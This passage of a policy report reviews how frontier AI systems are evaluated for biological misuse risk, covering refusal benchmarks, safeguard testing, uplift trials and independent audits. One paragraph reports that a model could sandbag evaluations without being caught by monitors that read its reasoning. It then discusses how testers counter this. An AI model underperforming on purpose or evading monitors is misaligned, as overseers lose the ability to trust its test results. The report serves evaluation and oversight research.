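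This trade-off can change over time. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct refusals had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, with almost no loss on the harmless prompts. GPT-5.5 had fallen from 67% to 52% and Grok 4.20 from 80% to 68%, while Claude Opus 4.8 had stayed the same. The model names had not changed, so refusal scores should be reported with the test date as well as the model name.

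BioTIER puts each question directly, with no follow-up, and it counts any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, even an inaccurate one. A bad score therefore shows that a model will discuss a dangerous subject, not that its advice would work. Even less can be inferred about what a model knows from a good score, because the model may have refused questions it could have answered.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example of how refusals can make a model seem to lack a skill it has. SecureBio tested two versions on the ABC-Bench screening task. The version OpenAI planned to release refused outright. A version without refusal training set a new record, although the approach it found would be inconvenient in practice.

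Refusals also make models hard to score. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at the screening task. Counting those refusals as zeros would make two of the strongest models look less capable than an open-weight one. Liu and colleagues left refusals out of the average, so the score covers only the questions a model answered, which may be the easier or less dangerous ones. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 100% on DNA design even though it refused more than half of the attempts.

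A model can refuse a task and still give part of the answer. SecureBio found that when GPT-5.5 declined to help with the screening task, it typically still submitted a partly correct solution. A grader who looked only for refusal wording would have counted these responses as safe.

Capability tests therefore need a version of the model without refusal training, which usually only the developer can supply. The results matter even if the public never gets that version. Anthropic sells one underlying model as both Fable and Mythos, with different safeguards. Someone who stole the model's parameters might also be able to remove the safeguards.

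Safeguard tests measure how well the protections around a model, including its classifiers, work as a whole. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, says there is no agreed way to judge this. It makes seven recommendations under four principles. Companies should report results on shared benchmarks, including how often their safeguards block harmless requests and how easily someone can get around the safeguards. They should report separately on each form in which they offer a model, since an approved laboratory and a member of the public may face different safeguards. Requirements should become stricter as a model's uplift grows, even within one capability tier, and vetted researchers should be able to get fuller access under closer oversight.

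Treating each form of access separately, as GovAI does, would prevent misleading reassurance. Otherwise, a company could truthfully report that its public model refuses nearly all dangerous requests while the same model, with looser settings, reaches thousands of users through a partner. GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mainly cover safeguards built into the model and omit parts of the wider system, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine all of these, but nobody has yet shown that such a combined rating predicts how well a company would stop a determined attacker.

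### Testing biological AI models

Refusal tests make little sense for a biological AI model that takes in one sequence and produces another. The model doesn't converse with users, so it has no way to decline a request, and the same output might be used to develop a vaccine or a weapon. Evaluators have to ask which abilities would be dangerous regardless of who uses them.

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) propose that developers test models before release, starting with abilities that could lead to harm on the scale of a pandemic. They draw on biologists' long experience of deciding which experiments need extra oversight, such as those that might make a pathogen spread more easily or escape immunity. This approach would not affect most biological models, since tasks like predicting the shape of an ordinary enzyme have little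 to do with epidemics.

Dangerous abilities are harder to check in a biological model than in a language model. Evaluators can compare a language model's answer about virology with what experts know, but the only sure way to find out whether a newly designed pathogen works is to make it, which would create the danger the test was meant to prevent. Evaluators can instead test a biological model on harmless proteins or see how well it predicts published results. Both methods leave doubt about whether the model would do as well on something dangerous and new.

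Even an imperfect test of capability may be a better guide to risk than a model's size. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a report from a consortium of engineering biologists, calls training compute a poor proxy for risk in such tools and capability a better one. Evo 2, for example, used only about a fifth of the compute that brings a model under the EU's strictest rules.

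*Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon and colleagues, RAND, December 2026) sets out an "if-then" strategy, in which governments or companies choose in advance the policy response that will follow if a tool gains a specified hazardous capability. Some of the responses are preparations that policymakers can make before any tool reaches the threshold. Berke and colleagues say that no existing mechanism ties guardrails to specific advances of this kind. Participants in an earlier expert workshop, described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, strongly supported the idea and wanted specific, measurable indicators of risk instead of broad hypothetical scenarios.

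An if-then rule needs someone to measure whether its condition is met and someone who can carry out the response. Both are difficult with biological models. University groups with no safety staff build many of them, and most of the advanced tools have at least one open-source component, so it may be too late to withdraw a tool by the time anyone tests it. That is a good reason to prepare responses that do not depend on the developer, such as better screening of DNA orders. RAND is working on measurement through its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, which builds on an earlier index that rated tools on features such as their misuse potential, accessibility and technical maturity.

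Biological models and language models need to be tested together as well as separately, because people increasingly use them together. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents may come to coordinate several biological tools through a whole project, from planning to laboratory automation, which could let people use tools they could not run alone. In ABLE, one of SecureBio's two tests of this combined use, an agent uses biological models to work through a dual-use protein design project. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than any other model on the steps it attempted but refused the highest-level planning.

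In ReproBAIT, an agent tries to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific paper that describes it. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. If agents can do this reliably, keeping a dangerous tool private will provide less protection than it used to, unless its makers also withhold the details of how they built it.

### A standard for reporting results

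Good tests are of limited use to outsiders if companies publish only the scores. OpenAI, for example, rewrote a benchmark called ProtocolQA so that models had to answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader unaware of the change might compare the new score with older ones and think the model had got worse.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. A report should cover six things:

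- **Threat relevance:** which capability and threat the test concerns, what result would rule the capability in or out, and an example question
- **Construction and scoring:** how many questions there are, who or what marks them, and how often markers agree
- **Elicitation:** the exact version of the model, which safeguards were active, and how the testers tried to get its best performance
- **Model performance:** average or maximum scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty
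- **Baseline:** who the human participants were and how their test differed from the model's, or why there were none
- **Interpretation:** what the company concludes, what evidence would change its mind, how long it had to study the results before release, and whether anyone involved disagreed

With these details, a reader can tell whether two companies' scores measure the same thing. A score of 50% from one run of a model with its safeguards on is not comparable with 50% averaged over ten runs of a model without them. Requiring companies to state which results would rule a capability in or out also makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome score, especially if they write those results down before testing. The October GovAI report found that the EU's AI Office cannot easily compare companies' biological evaluations, and a common standard of this kind would help.

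Company reports fell well short of the standard when McCaslin and colleagues published it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to reports from spring 2025. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria in full or in part, even for its best-documented test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23.

Some details might help an attacker, such as which dangerous questions a model answers best. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a company leave these out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. They also acknowledge that the checklist measures how well a company reports a test, not whether the test was good. A company could describe a weak evaluation in full detail, though readers would then be able to see that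 it was weak.

### Objections to the method

Capability tests soon become too easy for new models. Once several models score 100%, as on ABC-Bench's robot task, the test can no longer distinguish them or show how fast they are improving. SecureBio has responded by writing harder tests, such as World-Class Bio, which has 96 questions that only a few specialists in the world could answer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, about nine points more than OpenAI's previous flagship. At that pace, this test may soon be too easy as well. Easy tests are still somewhat useful for screening. A small or specialised language model that passes basic questions needs weeks of expensive testing, but one that fails them even after evaluators have made a good effort to help it probably does not.

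Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Chance can also mislead testers who make only a few attempts. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation that gave an upper limit for the annual risk of a catastrophe (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to lower that limit to 1%, and even a 1% success rate might be enough for a patient attacker who could recognise a correct answer.

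Automated benchmarks are easy to repeat, so a company can largely remove the effect of chance by running them many times. Repetition does not help if every run uses the same poor prompt or lacks a tool that users will have. To avoid underestimating the model, testers need versions of it that do not refuse requests, good software tools, people who know the subject and enough time. They also need to leave a margin for improvements that users will discover after release.

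A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could do this in evaluations without being caught by OpenAI's monitors, which read its written reasoning. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety rules. OpenAI still concludes that the field needs ways of checking models that do not depend on their written reasoning.

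Testers have some defences against sandbagging. They can train a copy of the model on similar tasks, which tends to bring out hidden abilities, and they can look for suspicious gaps, such as a model that excels at molecular biology but fails at closely related virology. Sandbagging also casts doubt only on results that show a model lacks an ability, because a model cannot do well on a well-designed task without the skill being tested. It therefore does little to undermine the decision to treat current models as able to help novices, but it matters more for the judgement that they cannot yet replace a world-leading specialist.

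Results also go out of date quickly. By the end of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had replaced the models in the ABC-Bench paper several times. Automated tests suit this pace because a team can run them again within days, and SecureBio now publishes its scores on a dashboard that it updates as new models appear. Slower studies, such as trials with human participants, will usually describe a model that is no longer the latest. Companies can also change safeguards without announcing a new model, as the BioTIER retests suggest, so models need testing after release as well as before.

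*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. A model's real capability is the best result anyone could get from it by any method, but testers see only the best result from the methods they tried. Success in testing therefore proves that the model can do a task, while failure shows only that these testers did not get it to do the task with the methods they used.

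Better testing cannot close this gap, but its size varies greatly. If a model fails easy versions of a task after skilled people have spent weeks trying to help it succeed, it is unlikely to have a hidden ability to do the hard version. A developer has little reason to be confident that a model is below a threshold if it narrowly misses that threshold after a few days of testing. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations should not be the main way to ensure AI systems are safe. The company frameworks partly reflect this view by requiring safeguards for a model that testers cannot show to be well below a threshold.

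Under such a rule, a company adds protections when a test is doubtful. The gap becomes dangerous when a company uses a doubtful test to justify reducing them. To relax the ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic would need much stronger evidence than the inconclusive results that led it to adopt them.

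## Whether test scores predict what people can do in a laboratory

Benchmarks test a model by itself, but uplift also depends on the person using it. Ho and Berg argued in 2025 that the tests then in use missed the physical obstacles that make sceptics doubt the danger. They argued that answering the sceptics would probably require studies of people doing laboratory work.

An uplift trial usually assigns people at random to two groups, gives one group an AI model and compares how well both do the same task. The comparison group usually has internet access, since an attacker would have it too. Anthropic expects AI to help more than the internet does because online information is often contradictory or misleading, and a website cannot help someone who gets stuck partway through an unfamiliar procedure.

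The success rate of people using AI means little without a comparison group. In the largest laboratory trial so far, 69% of the beginners with AI learned to keep human cells growing, compared with 55% of those with only the internet, so the first figure alone would make AI look more helpful than it was. A trial will understate what AI adds if the comparison group can read the AI-written summaries that search engines now show, and overstate it if the group can't use ordinary sources such as videos.

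### Active Site's randomised trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran that trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Its paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describes 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. A statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks they worked by themselves in a fully equipped laboratory, four hours a day. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to find suitable methods and choose the right materials.

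The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety classifiers switched off. Five tasks, all using low-risk materials, stood in for parts of the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the number of people who completed all three "core" tasks. The scientists who marked the samples did not know which group each came from.

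Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
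|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, which the AI group also completed about six days sooner.

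### How little nine completions can rule out

The main result depends on nine completions. One more in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If we treat the internet group's rate as exact, that interval corresponds to between about one and about 13 completions among the 77 people in the AI group.

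The researchers planned the trial expecting far more people to finish, about 14 (18.8%) in the internet group and 31 (40.4%) in the AI group. With so few completions, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant nine or ten completions with AI, nearly twice as many as in the internet group. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, so it is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

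The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but they put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. Unplanned analyses deserve less weight because researchers can choose among many of them after seeing the data, but the other models they tried here gave broadly similar overall estimates.

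The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. These results are not independent, because the same people went on from one step to the next, and a group that happened to be slightly more able would probably lead at most of them. Together, the results suggest that AI gave modest help with individual steps, but they do not show whether it helped more people finish.

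Success was also concentrated in a few people. In the internet group, 18% assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at the other, only one or two people would have done both, but five did. Some beginners, whether through talent or persistence, can complete both tasks without AI. The average effect of AI on a group of students is a poor guide to how much it would help people like them.

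### Smaller and computer-based trials

Before Active Site published its results, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory reported a much smaller laboratory trial in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). They gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a routine three-day task with harmless bacteria. Three of the five who could use OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports a total of three for the internet-only group, but the successes it describes add up to two.

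An expert also helped participants who got stuck, and Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was so easy for the comparison group that the trial couldn't reveal much uplift. Active Site's trial had the opposite problem, since hardly anyone in either group finished. Ideally, few people could complete the task without AI but many could if AI helped, and researchers can't easily identify such a task before running the trial.

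Written and computer-based trials have found larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the earlier finding that novices with AI can beat experts on biology tests. The study had 57 participants and eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The models again dated from around mid-2025. AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The headline figure of 4.16 times (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds.

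Only ten people, all without a science background, answered the written questions. They alternated between working with and without AI, so each served as their own comparison. The other 47 could program, and most did a single coding task. The study therefore has many answers from few people, and its average might have been different with ten other volunteers.

On one long virology problem, novices with AI did no better than those without it, scoring 53% compared with 58%. Everyone had received the main scientific paper on the subject, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI could not help by finding the right source. That would fit the idea that much of AI's benefit in written tests comes from finding information. But the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is weak evidence for any explanation.

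Anthropic has run several trials in which participants write a plan but do not carry it out. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. Zhang and colleagues report that trials of this kind showed notable uplift and contributed to the stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. The Future of Life Institute listed no such trials at six other developers, although OpenAI had run one in 2024 with an earlier model.

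In 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1 for their written protocols, compared with 0.37 for those with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference. The graders judged that even the best protocols were not fully viable. A protocol can earn most of the marks and still contain an error that would make it fail, so a score 1.7 times as high does not mean that a biologist would be 1.7 times as likely to succeed.

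| Trial | Participants | Models | Result with AI | Result without AI | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | o1 | 3 of 5 succeeded at first attempt | 1 of 5 | Too small for a firm conclusion |
| Laboratory, Active Site | 153 novices | Mid-2025 | 4 of 77 completed the core tasks | 5 of 76 | Ratio of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Computer-based, Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Mainly mid-2025 | Over 17% accuracy | About 5% | Odds ratio of 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
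| Written plans, Anthropic | 33 PhD-level biologists | 2026 | Average score of 0.64 | 0.37 | Statistically significant |

### Why people gain less in the laboratory

Part of the gap comes from how each trial measured success. Zhang's team averaged accuracy over many answers, so small improvements could add up. Someone who completed only two of the three core tasks received no credit on Active Site's main measure. It is fairer to compare the three-and-a-half-fold increase in accuracy with Active Site's pooled estimate of 1.42 for a single task. The laboratory effect still looks smaller, but by less than the headline results suggest.

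Novices also seem to use only part of a model's ability. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices in Zhang's study scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while o3 alone had scored 44%. This gap appeared even though they only had to answer written questions. In the laboratory, novices also had to decide what to ask. Experts usually write benchmark questions, and they know which details matter and use the right terms. A beginner may leave out the detail that explains why an experiment failed, or may not recognise a wrong answer.

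Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. More practice with AI might have helped, although participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully.

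Participants also faced obstacles other than a lack of manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports SecureBio and RAND's analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. The analysis focused on the DNA task, which began with choosing the right materials and method. Participants could do this part entirely on a computer, so AI should have been most useful there.

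The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had asked for several items, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 33 had used the right materials in their last attempt, and only 29 of those had also used the right method. Twelve of these 29 (41%) succeeded, whereas the original count would have implied a success rate of 21% at the hands-on stage.

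If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people would have completed the DNA task instead of 12, or nearly a third of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may have been more capable in other ways. But bad advice could explain a good deal of the disappointing result, and a better model could correct that advice without improving anyone's manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

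The Los Alamos researchers saw a cruder example in early sessions, when a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to disappear when the researchers switched to o1, though participants then complained that its long answers slowed them down.

### What forecasters had expected

The Active Site result surprised most of the 77 people who had made forecasts of it. Parry and colleagues report a median prediction that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. In the AI group, 27% would have been about 21 people, but only four finished.

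The virologists were furthest off. Their median predictions were 40% with AI and 30% without it, while the superforecasters predicted 16% and 8%. Experts may forget how hard laboratory work is for a beginner, but the survey included only 17 virologists, so the difference between the groups could also be partly due to chance.

Sixty-five of the forecasters answered a second survey after learning the result. When asked again about the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%, but the split in responses shows that the forecasters disagreed a good deal about what the trial meant. Leaving an estimate unchanged can be reasonable, because someone who thinks most of the risk comes from accidents or trained attackers would learn little from a trial of undergraduates.

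The forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. But their median prediction for the AI group's success rate was only 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. In a group of 77, 7% would be about five completions, compared with four in the original trial.

That prediction looks cautious now that Rodriguez's team has found how many of the mistakes came from the models. Forecasters underestimated AI on the virology benchmark and overestimated it in this trial, so their predictions are a poor substitute for running the trial again.

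### Novices or trained people

Researchers disagree about whether novices are the right people to study. The best argument for studying them is that there are so many of them. A country with 300 million people and 200,000 biologists has about 1,500 people for every biologist. If the wish to cause mass death were equally common in both groups, biologists would pose as much total risk as novices only if each biologist were about 1,500 times as likely to succeed. Novices are also easier to recruit and compare, because nearly all of them start with little relevant skill.

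Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not rely on inexperience for protection. Active Site's trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But few participants completed all the tasks, and the trial supplied the laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to find.

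Those who prefer to study trained people argue that studies of novices give a late warning. A biologist can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, so an improved model may help biologists long before it helps beginners. Chan and colleagues note that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Some past attackers also had expertise. Aum Shinrikyo had members with scientific training, and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters was a specialist.

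Some evidence suggests that trained people gain more from AI than novices do, but all of it comes from written work. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's trial with biologists found a clear benefit but did not include novices for comparison. No published laboratory trial seems to have measured how much AI helps people with laboratory training.

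Trained biologists can range from recent graduates to professors, so a small trial could easily put more of the stronger ones in one group. Researchers could reduce this problem by having each person do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. They would still have to find two tasks of equal difficulty and allow for what people learn from the first. In an essay for METR, which evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, adds that success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure, and that trials with experts would need more careful oversight.

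The two kinds of trial are relevant to different company thresholds. Active Site's participants had about as much training as the people described in OpenAI's High threshold, or slightly less, and most had not yet finished the undergraduate degree that Anthropic gives as an example for CB-1. Their results provide almost no evidence about CB-2, which concerns replacing world-leading specialists. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, says that Anthropic's decision on CB-2 depends mostly on exercises in which people work with the model and judge its ideas and advice. Companies now treat the novice threshold as crossed, so trials with trained people are more urgently needed.

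### How far the 2025 results apply to newer models

The internet group's results should stay useful longer than the AI group's. They show how far beginners can get in 156 hours without AI, which experts had disagreed about, and future trials can use them as a baseline. The AI group used models that their makers have since replaced several times.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with novices using 2026 models. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could do by itself, but the test was a simulation with harmless organisms and did not measure how much the model would help a person. No published laboratory trial therefore confirms or contradicts Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1, the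 company's novice threshold.

The 2025 trial probably understates what a beginner could do with today's models. These models make fewer mistakes, people have had more practice with them, and newer software lets them analyse data or control equipment. A determined attacker could also spend more than eight weeks on the work. But the trial was easier for both groups than an attack would be, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. Better models may do little to remove some of those obstacles.

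Preparing and running Active Site's trial took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. Righetti puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. He thinks money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can organise such studies.

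Righetti proposes that researchers run trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and use the results to interpret scores on faster benchmarks. For example, if a trial found large uplift from models above a certain benchmark score, a company could treat that score as a warning in the next model it tested. He also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because building reliable ones can take months.

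Under this plan, a company might release a model and learn months later that it was more dangerous than expected from its benchmark scores. Righetti thinks that may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the company can still tighten safeguards. The maker of an open-weight model cannot tighten safeguards on copies people have already downloaded, so a trial would have to finish before release to be of much use.

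## Independent assessment: who checks, with what access, and who pays

When a company publishes a benchmark score or trial result, outsiders usually have to trust that it ran the test properly and reported everything that mattered. The fifth premise is that trust is not enough, because a worrying result can delay a product or require expensive safeguards. An outside check helps only if the assessor can see the evidence and report an unwelcome conclusion without suffering for it.

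### What independence consists of

An assessor can be free of a company in one respect and depend on it in another. Six questions help to separate the possibilities:

- Who selects the assessor? A company that can choose may pick one known for being lenient.
- Who pays? An assessor who needs the company's next contract has a reason to keep the company happy.
- What may the assessor see? Someone who can use only the public version of a model may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.
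- Who sets the scope? A company can get an honest, favourable report by asking about the wrong thing.
- Who may publish? If the company can block a report, the public may see only the good ones.
- Must anyone act on the findings? Without such a duty, a company can receive a damning report and release the model anyway.

SecureBio describes three problems with independent assessment in biology. Developers give assessors different levels of access, often define the scope themselves, and are not required to act on the findings.

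An unpaid assessor can still depend on the company in other ways. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research without payment, but could use the model for only ten business days. METR relied heavily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The summary may well be accurate, but readers who know only that METR was unpaid have little idea how much of it METR could check.

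### Testers, evaluators, auditors and inspectors

The term "external testing" covers at least four arrangements. In the most limited, a company hires testers to help with its own evaluation. In Anthropic's trial of whether AI helps people acquire a biological weapon, for example, Deloitte graded the plans, and Anthropic decided what the grades meant for the model's safeguards.

In a third-party evaluation, the assessor tests a model and reaches its own conclusions, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. An audit covers the whole organisation, including how it protects its models from theft, uses them internally and makes safety decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information.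 This matters for biology because testing the model would not reveal that a company approves trusted-access customers carelessly or stores the model's parameters on a poorly protected server.

A government inspection adds legal power. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model without the company's consent, while a private assessor can see only what the company allows.

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing and governments to set the standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models, and that a private system avoids giving one institution too much power over AI. Several of the researchers work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The troubles of the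 US government's testing centre support their argument that governments lack capacity, but a private auditor without government backing can't compel a company to give it access to its files.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support:

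| Level | What auditors examine | Access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Limited |
| AAL-2 | Systems and risks across the company | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | Greater, though a company could still mislead the auditors |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | High, but not enough to rule out serious deception |
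| AAL-4 | The same full range | Enough to check whether the company is hiding something | Auditors can rule out deception that would materially change their findings |

In biology, an AAL-1 audit might check whether a company's test scores support its claim that a model falls below a threshold. An AAL-2 audit might also interview the people who decided the model was below the threshold and examine records of who received trusted access. At AAL-4, auditors would need good evidence that the company had not tested a weaker version of the model or withheld a second set of results.

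AAL-1 matches best practice at the start of 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and pilot projects to change this.

The levels measure how much an audit can establish at one moment, and its conclusions can go out of date within days. In the BioTIER retests, for example, some models' refusal rates had changed within weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and they want the conclusions to lapse when those conditions change.

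### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence that independence changes what assessors report comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that might pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. Auditors could not audit the same plant for more than three years and could lose their licence for filing false reports, among other safeguards.

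These safeguards did not work well. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues inferred that auditors often skipped some measurements and made up the readings.

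Working with the state regulator, they took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly moved about half to a new system for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
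- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants still under the old system. At these plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system reduced these false readings by 80%, to about 6% of all readings.

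Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement is therefore unlikely to have come only from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new system were also emitting 0.21 standard deviations less pollution than the others, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. The regulator punished large violations most severely, so accurate reports exposed these plants to the heaviest penalties.

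The experiment made all its changes at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the extra fee averaged 21,000 rupees while the extra work cost an estimated 26,000. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Without re-checks, a plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor, and without random assignment, an auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency. If the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements, auditors would have a reason to skip them.

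### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and AI differs in several ways. An engineer could repeat a pollution reading with standard equipment ten days later and expect a similar result. Evaluators of AI models have no comparable instrument for measuring uplift or determining whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist.

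Re-checking should work better for computer-marked benchmarks. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat. An assessor who misreported one result would have a 20% chance of having it re-checked, but one who misreported ten would have an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The re-checks would make systematic misreporting risky and add only a modest cost. Random re-checks would be less useful against a single false result on the most important test, so the second team should always repeat the tests with results closest to a threshold.

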